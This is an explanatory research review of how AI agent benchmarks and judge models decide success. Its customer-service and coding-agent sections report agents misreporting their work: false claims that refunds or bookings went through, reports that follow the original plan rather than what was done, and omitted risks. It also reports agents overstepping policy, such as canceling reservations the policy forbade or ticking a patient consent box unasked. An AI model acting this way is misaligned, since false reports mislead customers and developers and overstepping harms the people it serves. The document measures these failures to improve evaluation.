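Other researchers have also found that rules can wrongly approve runs. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) reports six runs that the rules counted as successes because earlier runs had left the website in the required state. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) examined a medical-records benchmark with 150 tasks that require the agent to change a record. For all 150, the grader judged the change from the transcript of the agent's run and never checked the record itself afterwards.

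A rule can also check real evidence but miss a success because that evidence is too narrow. A revised version of WebArena counts some tasks as successful only if the browser sends a particular request to the website. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tested an agent that works through a programming interface instead of a browser. The agent can create the forum post the user asked for, but the check would miss it because no browser sent the request.

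Rules did best on WorkArena, where they check records and fields in ServiceNow, a business software platform. In AgentRewardBench, experts agreed with all 34 of the rules' approvals, and the rules missed only 3 of 37 successes. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 WorkArena failures.

### Real websites and longer runs

Outside researchers can't inspect an airline's or a shop's database, so tests on live websites depend on people or judge models reading recordings. By early 2025, some developers were reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, one of these tests. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 websites. At least two people labeled each run from its screenshots and actions, and a third settled any disagreement. OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61.3% of the tasks and Claude Computer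 Use 3.7 on 56.3%, while the other four agents scored 28% to 31%.

Much of this gap came from differences between the tasks. A simple program that searched Google and opened a result could solve 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. The rest may reflect WebVoyager's judge model, which reads the agent's final answer and often treated false claims in it as true.

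Xue and colleagues therefore built their own judge, WebJudge, which ignores the final answer. It works in three steps:

1. A model lists the requirements in the user's request.
2. It describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5 and discards those with low ratings.
3. It reads the requirements, the remaining screenshots and the list of actions, and gives a verdict.

With OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge's verdicts matched the human labels 85.7% of the time, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge using the same model. WebJudge overestimated the success rates of all six agents when it used GPT-4o, by an average of 7.8 points, and underestimated all six when it used o4-mini, by an average of 3.8 points.

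The second step matters most for long runs. Operator often produced more than 100 screenshots. WebVoyager's judge reads so many that it misses important details, while another judge reads only the last one and misses anything that happened earlier. Both judges agreed with people less as Operator's runs got longer, whereas WebJudge's agreement stayed fairly high even at 80 steps.

In a long run, correct later steps can also hide an early mistake. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), a test of judges on long desktop tasks, an agent draws the wrong shape, then recolors and exports it exactly as requested. The later steps look right, so a judge has to go back to the drawing to catch the error.

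Scores on Online-Mind2Web have risen since 2025. People scored Operator at 61.3%, while *BrowserForge* (2026) lists 78.7% for an agent called Navigator and says the scores it lists come from a version of WebJudge. Human and WebJudge scores for Operator differed by only 2.3 points, so most of the increase is probably real.

*WebRetriever* (2026) reports 97.0% agreement with human labels for a judge that also reads the requests the browser sent to the website. The requests show which search filters the site received, even when a screenshot doesn't. But this judge used a newer model than the judges it beat, so the requests may not explain all of the improvement.

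### A verifier that searches every screenshot

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a more elaborate judge, the Universal Verifier:

1. A model writes a checklist from the user's request, without seeing what the agent did.
2. It rates every screenshot's relevance to every item on the checklist, and keeps the most relevant ones for each item.
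3. It extracts evidence from those screenshots and drops items that don't apply, such as a second-choice product when the first was in stock.
4. It compares a score based only on the agent's actions and statements with one that includes the screenshots. Where they conflict, the screenshots count.
5. It looks for side effects the user didn't ask for.
6. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.
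7. It identifies what went wrong and at which step.

Judging one run with 47 screenshots took 65 calls to a model. Checking this thoroughly can catch errors that most people would miss. In one case, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a score by 6.2%, although the research abstract on its screen gave the figure as 2.8%.

The verifier scores the agent's work separately from whether the task succeeded. An agent that finds the right product but is blocked by a login page can get full marks for its work, even though the task counts as a failure.

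Rosset and colleagues compared the verdicts of three judges with human labels on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent. Their in-house experts labeled 140 runs, and outside contractors labeled 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web.

| Judge | False approvals, in-house set | False rejections, in-house set | False approvals, contractors' set | False rejections, contractors' set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
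| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The paper's abstract describes this as a fall in false approvals from at least 45% and 22% to near zero. The researchers credit the verifier's design more than its model. Their data support that claim for overall agreement. With GPT-5.2 in all three judges, kappa on the in-house set was 0.64 for the Universal Verifier, 0.43 for WebVoyager's judge and 0.33 for WebJudge.

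Counting only false approvals, the choice of model mattered more than the judge's design. When the researchers ran the Universal Verifier on GPT-4o, it approved 36% of the failures in the in-house set, not far below the 45% for WebVoyager's judge on the same model. GPT-5.2 is much stricter, and it also made the two older judges reject many more successes.

The 1% may also be too low, because the verifier's designer went through 32 versions over three weeks, checking them against human labels for the in-house set. The 8% on the contractors' set is a better guide to new tasks, although all the runs came from one agent.

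The researchers also used the Universal Verifier to rescore finished WebVoyager runs, which helps separate the effect of the benchmark's easy tasks from that of its lenient judge. An agent using GPT-5 scored 90.6% with WebVoyager's own judge and 71.0% with the verifier. Fara-7B fell from 74.6% to 37.9%. The lower figures are probably too low, since the verifier rejected about a third of the successes in both labeled sets.

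### Labels that changed after people saw the verdict

The contractors judged every run twice. First they saw the task, the recording and the verifier's checklist without its scores. Then they saw the verifier's verdict and reasons, and said whether they agreed. They changed about one in six of their judgments on whether the task had succeeded. Of the 34 changes, 31 were from success to failure, in agreement with the verifier.

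| Universal Verifier compared with | Labels before seeing its verdict | Labels after seeing its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 79% | 91% |
| False approvals | 5% | 4% |
| False rejections | 62% | 35% |

The main comparison of the three judges uses the revised labels. The verifier's rate of false approvals is low with either set of labels, but its rate of false rejections is much lower with the revised ones because the contractors had come to agree with many of its rejections. The published rates imply that the number of runs labeled as successes fell from about 30 to about 17 out of 106.

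Some of these changes were clearly improvements. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set all the right filters, and a contractor approved the run at first. The contractor changed the verdict after reading in the verifier's explanation that a cheaper car was still visible in the results. The contractor wrote that the verifier's reasons had made them more careful about "rewarding plausibility over verified completion."

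Others may have changed their minds because the verifier's reasons were worded confidently. The contractors never saw WebJudge's reasons for approving a run, so only the verifier's could have swayed them. Even the earlier labels weren't fully independent of the verifier, because the contractors could see its checklist. A better test would have other people settle each disputed fact, such as the price of the car, without knowing which verdict it supports.

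WebJudge with o4-mini agreed with the revised labels 64% of the time, compared with the 85.7% that Xue and colleagues measured on the same benchmark. The two figures come from different agents and from different human judges, who applied different standards.

Rosset and colleagues also questioned the labels in AgentRewardBench. One of their experts rechecked 30 runs that the original experts had called successes and disputed 8. In one of these, the user wanted the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose a phone screenshot.

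The paper's 27% "false positive rate" is the share of success labels that the expert disputed, not the share of failures that the original experts approved. With 30 runs, the true share could be from about 14% to 44%. The figure also reflects one person's reading of the rules, and nobody rechecked the failures in the same way.

Even so, errors in the success labels could considerably change the rules' measured recall. If 27% of the 295 success labels were wrong, and the rules had rejected all of those runs, recall would rise from 56% to 76%, because some rejections that had looked too strict would have been correct.

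### Predicting success or finding proof

A judge also needs instructions for cases where the recording doesn't show whether the task succeeded. *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested two instructions on AgentRewardBench's recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL on the same 300 tasks. Under *prediction*, the judge had to say whether the task had probably succeeded. Under *certification*, it could approve a run only if the recording supported success.

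| Judge, given the final screenshot | Claude's lead under prediction | Claude's lead under certification |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | 8.33 points | 1.33 points |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 6.00 points | 4.83 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 9.50 points | 7.50 points |

With Astra as the judge, requiring proof cut Qwen's success rate from 18.33% to 13.17% and Claude's from 26.67% to 14.50%. Claude still came first, but a developer who saw only the lower figures might decide that it wasn't worth switching to. The reductions with the other two judges could have been due to chance. When Astra could also see up to two earlier screenshots, Claude's lead with proof required rose to 3.33 points.

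In another test, Astra could mark a run as unresolved. It found evidence of success in 14.3% of Claude's runs and 13.0% of Qwen's, and marked 23.2% of Claude's runs and 12.7% of Qwen's as unresolved. Claude's lead would be 11.8 percentage points if all the unresolved runs had succeeded and 1.3 points if they had all failed.

The choice of reference matters just as much. Claude's lead is 10.67 points by the experts' labels and 0.67 by the benchmarks' programmed rewards.

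Correcting each agent's score separately can make the comparison between agents less accurate. Astra's certification scores were 6.50 points lower than the programmed rewards for Qwen and 5.83 points lower for Claude. These errors almost canceled, so the gap between the agents was off by 0.67 points. After a standard correction, Qwen's score was 1.52 points too low and Claude's was 5.37 points too high. Both scores were closer to the programmed rewards, but the gap was off by 6.89 points.

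Wang and colleagues instead suggest estimating the lead directly. People label both agents' runs on a random sample of tasks, and the judge scores all the tasks:

estimated lead = Ȳ_S + β × (Z̄ − Z̄_S)

Ȳ_S is the lead in the sample according to human labels, Z̄_S is the lead in the sample according to the judge, and Z̄ is the lead on all the tasks according to the judge. The weight β depends on how closely the judge's results follow the human labels. Suppose the lead in the sample is 14 points by human labels and 12 by the judge's results, but the judge's results give a lead of only 8 points on all the tasks. The sample seems to favor the leading agent, so with β = 0.5 the estimate falls to 14 + 0.5 × (8 − 12) = 12 points. If the judge is equally biased in the sample and overall, that bias cancels out.

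With 50 labeled pairs, this reduced the average squared error by 17% to 37% compared with using the human labels alone, but it still identified the leader with confidence in only about 48% to 62% of samples.

### Second row, second column

One of the 300 tasks shows what the two instructions do. The user asked for the page of the product in the second row and second column of a grid. Qwen wrongly clicked the second product in the first row, while Claude clicked the right one. Each agent ended on a normal product page.

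| Evidence given to the judge | Instruction | Qwen (wrong) | Claude (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recording | Prediction | Approved | Approved |
| Original recording | Certification | Not approved | Not approved |
| Grid positions and linked pages added | Prediction | Approved only before they were added | Approved |
| Grid positions and linked pages added | Certification | Not approved | Approved |

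The final screenshot shows a product but not where it had been in the grid. Given that uncertainty, the judge passed both agents under the prediction instruction and neither under the certification instruction. It therefore rated the two agents equally under each instruction, though only one had succeeded.

Adding earlier screenshots didn't help, because the requested position was off the screen. The researchers then supplied saved layout data showing which product was in each position and which page it led to. With this data, the judge assessed both agents correctly under either instruction. A stricter instruction alone could prevent the false approval, but the judge needed the layout data to avoid the false rejection as well.

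In another task, more evidence removed Claude's apparent lead over Qwen instead of increasing it. The user asked for a "Development Laptop (PC)", and the confirmation page named a Dell XPS 13. Under prediction, the judge decided that Qwen had bought the wrong computer and approved only Claude. A saved product page showed that the two names referred to the same laptop.

### Which reference should count as the outcome?

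When a task changes something, such as a database record or a setting, the best way to judge the result is to inspect what was changed. In *OpenComputer* (2026), programs that inspected the software's state matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, compared with 95 for a judge model. The tasks were designed so that programs could check them, which is harder to do for everyday requests. The check also has to compare the state before and after the run, or it may credit the agent with a change it didn't make.

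Many web tasks change nothing because the user only wants an answer. The outcome is the answer the user receives, and a person or a model has to check its meaning against the facts. A rule that requires an exact phrase is a poor reference for these tasks, even though it gives the same result every time.

On live websites, careful human labels are often the best reference available, but they are still judgments of a recording. Gan and colleagues told their reviewers to rely first on the state of the website, then on screenshots, the log of actions, the agent's answer, and finally the agent's own notes, which could never override what the reviewers saw.

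Even a complete record can't establish what the user meant. In the screenshot task, people can agree on which picture the agent chose and still disagree about whether it met the request. A success label therefore combines a fact about what happened with a decision about what counts as good enough, and researchers need to publish both.

None of the three scorers should be treated as the true outcome for every task. Claude's lead over Qwen is probably closer to the experts' 10.67 points than to the rules' 0.67, because many of the rules rejected correct answers over their wording. If 8 in 30 of the experts' success labels were wrong for each agent, the lead would still be about 7.8 points. It would be much smaller only if most of the wrong labels were on Claude's runs, which can't be checked because the recheck didn't report results for each agent.

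## Customer-service agents that say the request was completed

Outside researchers can't inspect a real airline's database, but they can build a simulated airline, let an agent serve its customers, and compare what the agent told each customer with the records.

### How the database decides

In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a language model plays a customer who contacts an airline, a shop or a phone company. The agent talks to the customer, follows a written company policy, and uses tools to look up or change records.

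The airline and shop tasks use a grading rule from an earlier version, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). Each task lists the database changes that a correct agent would make, and software compares the final database with the result of those changes. In one task, the agent passes only if it tells the customer two correct amounts and its sole change is to return a particular item for a refund to a particular credit card. If the policy forbids what the customer wants, the correct agent changes nothing.

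In the phone company tasks, the customer also has a simulated phone and can, for example, turn off airplane mode. The agent passes if the phone ends up in the required state, such as having a working connection.

*ProST* (2025) tests small models on AppWorld, which it describes as having imitation versions of nine apps, including Amazon, Gmail and Venmo. The agent writes code to operate the apps, with no customer involved. Hand-written checks of the final database determine whether it succeeded. The agent can also record "success" or "fail" itself when it finishes.

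### How often the claim is false

Advani collected 9,876 τ²-bench runs from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and found 1,730 failures. A program sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. It labeled a run a *false success* if the message had a phrase like "has been processed", and an *honest failure* if it had a phrase like "I'm unable to". It labeled the run *ambiguous* if the message had both kinds of phrase or neither.

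False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks, 47% in the shop tasks and 3% in the phone tasks. In the shop tasks, that was about 421 of 895 failures, or 10% of all 4,029 runs. Across the three settings, 616 of the 9,876 runs (6.2%) were false successes.

The share of failures also varied between models, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model often reasoned that a request should have gone through, without checking whether it had.

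The program didn't compare the message with the agent's actions. Some of these agents may have truthfully reported doing the wrong thing, such as canceling a reservation that the policy didn't allow them to cancel. A person who read 100 of the runs labeled as false successes agreed with 92 of the labels.

The phone tasks may have so few false successes because the customer can look at the phone and say it still doesn't work. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because it rests on 15 cases in one setting. The phrases used for labeling mention refunds, bookings and orders, so they may fit the phone tasks less well.

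In AppWorld, the agent reported success in 75.8% of the failed runs in which it recorded a verdict (1,425 of 1,879). Advani counted only two of the four agent designs, because the other two never reported failure. The figure is a poor guide to current agents because the models tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder) are far behind today's and failed most of the tasks.

Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026), in *BABA-Bench*, tested 14 newer models on longer work, using 47 simulated cases based on real ones. The agent acts for a patient, for example by finding out which insurer pays for a walker, getting a prescription and ordering the walker. Software tracks every required outcome. Reviewers who couldn't see the grades found 717 final summaries that clearly claimed the case was complete, and 233 of these (32%) came from runs that had missed a required outcome. Such claims were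 right 88% of the time for Claude Opus 5 and 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The first two reviewers agreed only moderately (kappa 0.48), so the exact count depends on how people read the summaries.

The same false claims give very different percentages depending on the total. The table is calculated from the two papers' counts.

| | Share of failures | Share of all runs | Share of completion claims |
|---|---|---|---|
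| Airline | 45% | 10% | At least 11% |
| Shop | 47% | 10% | At least 12% |
| Phone company | 3% | 0.4% | At least 0.4% |
| AppWorld, two older designs | 76% of those with a verdict | 41% | 71% |
| *BABA-Bench* | 22% | 12% | 32% |

The last column matters most to a customer who has just heard that a refund is on its way. The "at least" figures are based on the assumption that every successful run ended with a claim of completion. Some ended with a correct refusal instead, so the true shares are higher.

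A false claim can also lead to further mistakes. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that never verified a flight booking, told the user it was complete, and added both flights to the user's calendar.

### Why judge models missed them

A company without a list of correct database changes might ask a judge model to read each conversation. Advani tested whether five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, could tell false successes from real ones. The best AUROC was 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Giving the judges the task's full requirements didn't help.

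Advani's explanation is that judges trust confident wording. The judges compared failed runs in which the agent claimed success with failed runs in which it admitted failure, and they gave the admitted failure the higher failure score in 70% to 82% of pairs. In another test, GPT-4o rewrote agents' admissions of failure as confident claims and left their actions unchanged. Two judges each changed their verdicts in 11 of 45 cases. But the wording of the last message can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved only from 0.58 to 0.64 when Advani removed that message.

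The AppWorld result, a best AUROC of 0.54, is weaker evidence against judges. The judges saw a list of the agent's actions and had to say whether the agent had completed the task. In two of the test's three versions, they also saw the task's instructions. Advani then measured how well their answers separated false successes from admitted failures. The agent had not completed the task in either group, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5. However, the judges did wrongly treat longer lists of actions as a sign of completion.

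### Classifiers that count words and actions

Advani also trained simple classifiers on labeled runs, using counts of words and word pairs for τ²-bench and counts of actions and action pairs for AppWorld. On tasks left out of training, the classifiers reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on τ²-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld.

If a company's staff could review 10% of τ²-bench runs, the runs flagged by the classifier would include 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for those flagged by the best judge. Half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms.

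The classifiers had an advantage over the judges because they learned from examples of this exact mistake. In AppWorld, agents that falsely reported success had often repeatedly read the same kind of data, such as payment histories, without changing anything. Agents that admitted failure had more often retried an order.

These patterns don't carry over well from one setting to another. Advani trained classifiers on airline conversations and tested them on shop conversations, and vice versa, and the best classifier averaged about 0.70. Adding 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new setting raised its average to 0.83, so a company would need to check some real outcomes before relying on such a classifier.

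The τ²-bench labels also make the classifier's task easier. Every false success contains a phrase claiming completion, because Advani defined the label that way, while some real successes are polite refusals, so a classifier can separate those two groups by wording alone. However, Advani found that removing the 30 most useful terms hardly changed the score, and that a classifier trained without the last message did almost as well. The useful patterns therefore extend beyond the phrases used to assign the labels.

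### A reservation that should still exist

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* compared a judge, GPT-4.1 mini, with the database check on 2,160 airline and shop conversations. The judge read the conversation and the log of tool calls, but not the company's policy or the correct result. It passed 929 (92.3%) of the 1,007 conversations that the database check failed. When asked twice, it gave the same answer 98.2% of the time.

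The two checks measure different things. In one conversation, a customer asked to cancel a reservation, and the agent canceled it against policy. The conversation ended politely, the customer got what they wanted, and the agent's report was true. The judge passed the conversation, but the database check failed it because the reservation should still have existed.

The database check can also be too strict, so two people labeled 120 of the conversations. By the paper's estimates, the judge passed about 92% of the conversations in which people thought the request had been handled wrongly, while the database check passed about 16%. The judge's high false approval rate therefore isn't just a result of the check's strictness, although the check did wrongly fail an estimated 11% of all conversations.

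The labeled set included 11 conversations in which the agent made a change that the policy prohibited and 55 in which it did everything right.

| Check | Prohibited changes approved, of 11 | Correct conversations rejected, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Was a change expected, and did one happen? | 0 | 2 |
| Database check | 0 | 9 |

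The policy made the stronger judge much stricter, but the judge then rejected most of the correct conversations too. The simple rule in the fourth row also approved none of the prohibited changes, but it rejected only 2 of the correct conversations. However, it can't check whether a refund went to the right card, and it missed 25 conversations in which the agent made an expected change wrongly or at the wrong time.

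Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, had more success using Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. It was given the tool calls and the customer's goal, and it put policy and results first. Of the conversations it approved, 20% had failed, compared with 40% of all conversations. Its AUROC of 0.73 is higher than any in Advani's test, partly because this test included failures that agents had admitted, which are easier to recognize. The judge ranked 25 agent set-ups in nearly the right order, but when two agents' success rates were less than 10 points apart, it ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time.

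### What the database leaves out

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested four judges, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on recorded τ-bench conversations from two older agents. One judge reversed a nine-point gap between the agents because it penalized a procedural habit that τ-bench's database check ignores.

An agent can reach the required outcome and still break rules. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of phone agents, notes that a final database can't show whether an agent revealed protected information along the way. According to Advani, *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the successes reported on τ-bench. In *BABA-Bench*, 254 of the 921 runs that reached every required outcome broke a rule. One agent ticked a box on a consent form confirming that the patient had reviewed when the permission would end, without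 ever asking the patient.

An agent can also fail the database check because of the simulated customer's mistake. In a conversation from *Beyond Task Completion*, the customer agreed to a $186 booking and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the booking. Barres and colleagues found that simulated customers made errors that prevented success in 13% of airline conversations and 12% of shop conversations.

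### Satisfied customers

Companies often ask customers how satisfied they are. Bodhwani and colleagues had three people rate 150 customer-service conversations from τ²-bench without knowing the outcomes. The agent had failed the task in 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfying, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so a satisfying rating gave no indication of whether the agent had completed the task. However, the raters were reading someone else's conversation, and a real customer might later notice that the refund never arrived.

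Some developers replace the customer's opinion with that of a simulated user. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real user who wanted a name, logo, banner and description for a YouTube channel. The researchers replayed the request with a simulated user and two agents, and the image-generation tool failed for both agents. One agent drew the logo and banner with code and delivered two image files. The other supplied only prompts to paste into an image generator, and its workspace was empty. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

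The paper gives this as an illustration and doesn't report how often it happens. Missing information probably wasn't the cause, because the researchers' standard set-up gives the simulated user details of the files and tells it to base its approval on them.

τ²-bench bases its score on the database, so a simulated user's mistaken approval doesn't directly change the score, but it can end the conversation before the agent corrects its error. Some tests of agents that build websites or documents use the simulated user's reaction as the score. The two YouTube agents would get equal credit on such a test.

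Developers may not notice that a simulated user approves too easily. Zhou and colleagues instructed some simulated users to accept broken work, then scored all the users with three existing sets of quality measures. The users told to accept broken work got higher combined scores than the others.

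## Coding agents' reports of their own work

Coding agents read and edit the files of a software project and run commands on it, often while the developer is doing something else. The agent's report may be the only account of the work that anyone reads, so the developer may never find out whether it is accurate.

A coding agent's report can mislead a developer by leaving something out or by stating something false. For example, an agent might notice a risk and not mention it, or say that tests passed without having run them. Omissions are harder to catch because the report contains no claim for the developer to check.

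### One action in eleven

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' reports with the logs in SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The agent writes the report, but the software that runs the agent logs every *tool call*, such as reading a file, editing it or running a command.

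Matching rules and a judge model linked each claim in a report to at most one action in the log. The researchers define *omission* as the share of actions that no claim refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions linked to a claim) / (all actions)

The average was 0.906, so a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions, or about one in eleven.

This mostly shows that reports are short. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Since each claim can be linked to only one action, a report with four claims can be linked to at most 4 of 59 actions, or 6.8%. The claim "all tests pass" is linked to only one action even if the agent ran the tests five times.

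The study's other measure of completeness, *recoverability*, has the same limit. A language model read only the report and listed the actions the report implied, using six types such as reading, writing and running commands. The researchers compared each list with the log using *F1*, which here is twice the number of matching items divided by the combined length of the two lists. The average was 0.20 and the median 0.14. But a list of four correct actions would score 2 × 4 / (4 + 59) = 0.13 against a log of 59 actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reject a similar score elsewhere in the paper for this reason.

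Most of the omitted actions probably don't need to be reported. An agent may open thirty files to find a bug, and the developer only wants to know about the bug. Omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, which is too small a difference to help decide which work to check. A few actions matter much more than the rest, but the omission rate weights all actions equally. About 0.3% of the 355,942 tool calls matched a pattern for commands that are hard or impossible to undo, such as deleting a folder.

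The study's most interesting result comes from comparing each report with the agent's plan and log. The researchers took the share of the report's steps that appear in the same order in the plan and subtracted the share that appear in the same order in the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but stops after the edit. If it then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests, both reported steps are in the plan but only one is in the log, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

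The median score was zero, so reports didn't generally favor the plan. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (rank correlation of 0.55). The comparison is coarse because it uses only types of action and most reports contain few claims. It still suggests that a report is least reliable about the order of events when the work hasn't gone as planned.

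### Asking questions about the work

Counting actions can't separate a trivial omission from a serious one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, introduced a test called CTXGAP that asks questions about the work instead. Agents worked on 37 bugs from open-source Python projects, each with hidden tests that determine whether the fix works. The agent had to investigate the bug, fix it, run the tests and report, and finally assess the remaining risks. After each of these four stages:

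1. A language model goes through the full record, including the agent's private reasoning, and lists facts such as failures, decisions and risks. It also rates their importance, and the researchers drop the trivial ones.
2. The model turns a sample of these facts into questions with reference answers.
3. The same model answers the questions from one version of the record at a time, without seeing the reference answers.
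4. It grades each answer with full, half or no credit.

This produced 4,799 usable questions.

| What the model could read | Score |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports and the user's instructions | 52.0% |
| The terminal history | 73.6% |
| The full record without the agent's reasoning | 89.0% |
| The full record | 92.7% |

The terminal history is what a developer could scroll back through, with some long outputs shortened. It was about four times as long as the reports and closed about half the gap between the reports and the full record.

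All the questions came from the full record, so its 92.7% mainly shows that they were answerable. The reports' 52.0% is more informative, but it isn't a failure rate, because nobody expects a report to contain every fact in the record.

The gap was still large when the fixes worked. Hidden tests confirmed 30 of the 37 fixes. By the end of the last stage of those tasks, the user had explicitly asked about remaining risks. The reports then scored 57.1% and the full record 91.9%, a gap of 34.8 points.

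The gap between the reports and the full record was also large for facts that a supervisor would probably want. Two models independently labeled 200 questions by whether the answer would matter to someone supervising the work. On the 125 that both considered relevant, the reports scored 55.3% and the full record 91.4%. The reports' score on these questions was only slightly higher than their overall 52.0%. If agents were good at choosing what to report, the difference should be much larger. However, the two report scores come from different samples, and no person checked whether the facts labeled relevant would have changed a decision.

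The readers in all these tests were also models. A model reads all 25,000 characters of a terminal history, which few developers would do, so developers would probably gain less from having it. But a developer can also open the changed code or ask the agent a question. When the researchers asked the agents the questions directly, the agents scored 93.6%, so a developer who knew what to ask could have gotten the missing information from the agent.

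The result also held with another model. When a DeepSeek model wrote, answered and graded its own questions about the same 37 sessions, the gap was 39.8 points, compared with 40.7 in the main test.

### An error page after a password change

One of the 37 tasks, a bug in Django (a widely used framework for building websites), illustrates a serious omission.

1. Django stores a code with each login session and compares it with a code calculated from the user's current details. If the two don't match, it logs the user out.
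2. With the agent's change, Django first calls a new fallback method when the codes don't match.
3. Some websites define their own type of user without building on Django's standard one, so their users may lack the new method. Calling it then causes an error, and the visitor gets a "500" error page instead of being logged out.
4. The agent had first connected this risk with a change to the website's secret key. It later worked out that an ordinary password change could also trigger the error, if the user then visited the site from another device.

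The fourth point, which the agent's reports did not convey, makes the risk much more serious because users change their passwords far more often than administrators change a secret key. A model that read only the reports failed the question about this risk all three times, while one that read the full record got it right all three times. Xu and colleagues note that this doesn't show a human supervisor made a wrong decision, but a developer would have had to discover the problem independently.

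Another of the paper's Django examples is much less worrying. The agent wrote two small scripts to test how Django starts a database program. Its report mentioned a test with a fake version of the program, but not the scripts' names or what each one did. The question was about those details, so the reports scored zero. Few developers would need them, but both examples count equally as a lost fact.

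Two people examined 195 of the facts that the model couldn't recover from the reports. By their estimates, the reports mentioned 55% to 59% of such facts without enough detail to answer the question, and didn't mention another 34% to 42%. Adding a mention to a report made no detectable difference to the score. Adding the relevant evidence raised the score 19 points more than adding only a mention, although the researchers could see the reference answers when they chose this evidence.

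Reports can also improve without getting longer. When Xu and colleagues had a model rewrite reports at about the same total length, using the full record, the score rose by 8.3 points. Telling the model which kinds of fact to concentrate on brought no detectable further gain. The improvement shows that the original reports used some of their space badly, but it closes only a small part of the gap. An agent writing its own report might also do worse than a model that goes back through the whole record.

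### Claims that the records don't support

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines the same SWE-chat sessions for *unfaithful* claims, which the agent's own records either contradict or don't fully support. An unfaithful claim can still be true, as when an agent presents a guess about the cause of a bug as established and the guess is right.

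Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. A developer who finds one such claim has good reason to check the rest of the report. Yang and colleagues don't offer 37% as an estimate for all of SWE-chat, partly because they couldn't settle some claims from the records. The developers in SWE-chat also chose to publish their sessions, so they may not be typical.

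The study used a separate set of 339 claims to find out what kinds of false claims agents make. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted it was wrong or unsupported.

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after 225 tests passed, but it had sent the changes to the wrong place. |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported that a to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14, when it had 10. |
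| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent said that a program doesn't print its final message in test mode, but the user's output contained the message. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a new version was running and healthy, but the health check had been of the old version. |

Some claims belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The shares also cover only mistakes that somebody noticed. People are more likely to notice a fix that doesn't work than a wrong count or a mistaken explanation, so overstated success probably makes up a smaller share of all unfaithful claims than of those counted here.

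In one case, a user told a coding agent that a program was failing because its database was missing tables. The agent added calls to a routine meant to create them, and reported that the tables would now exist before anything tried to use them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent looked at the routine again. The routine split a file of database commands into chunks and threw away any that began with a comment. Every chunk did, so the routine never created a table.

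The agent had made the changes it described, and a developer who compared the report with the edited code would have found the new calls in the right places. But the agent's claim about the effect of those changes was false. Restarting the server revealed this within moments, and the agent could have restarted it before writing its report.

Correcting a false claim took a median of three more messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded work by the agent. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because some cases took far longer. These times exclude the pauses before the user's next message, when the user may have been reading or testing. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions, but a failed fix would annoy users even if the agent had reported it accurately. The study can't measure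 the effects of false claims that no user noticed.

### Checking one claim at a time

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to list the checkable claims in a report and compare each with the agent's trajectory up to that point. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

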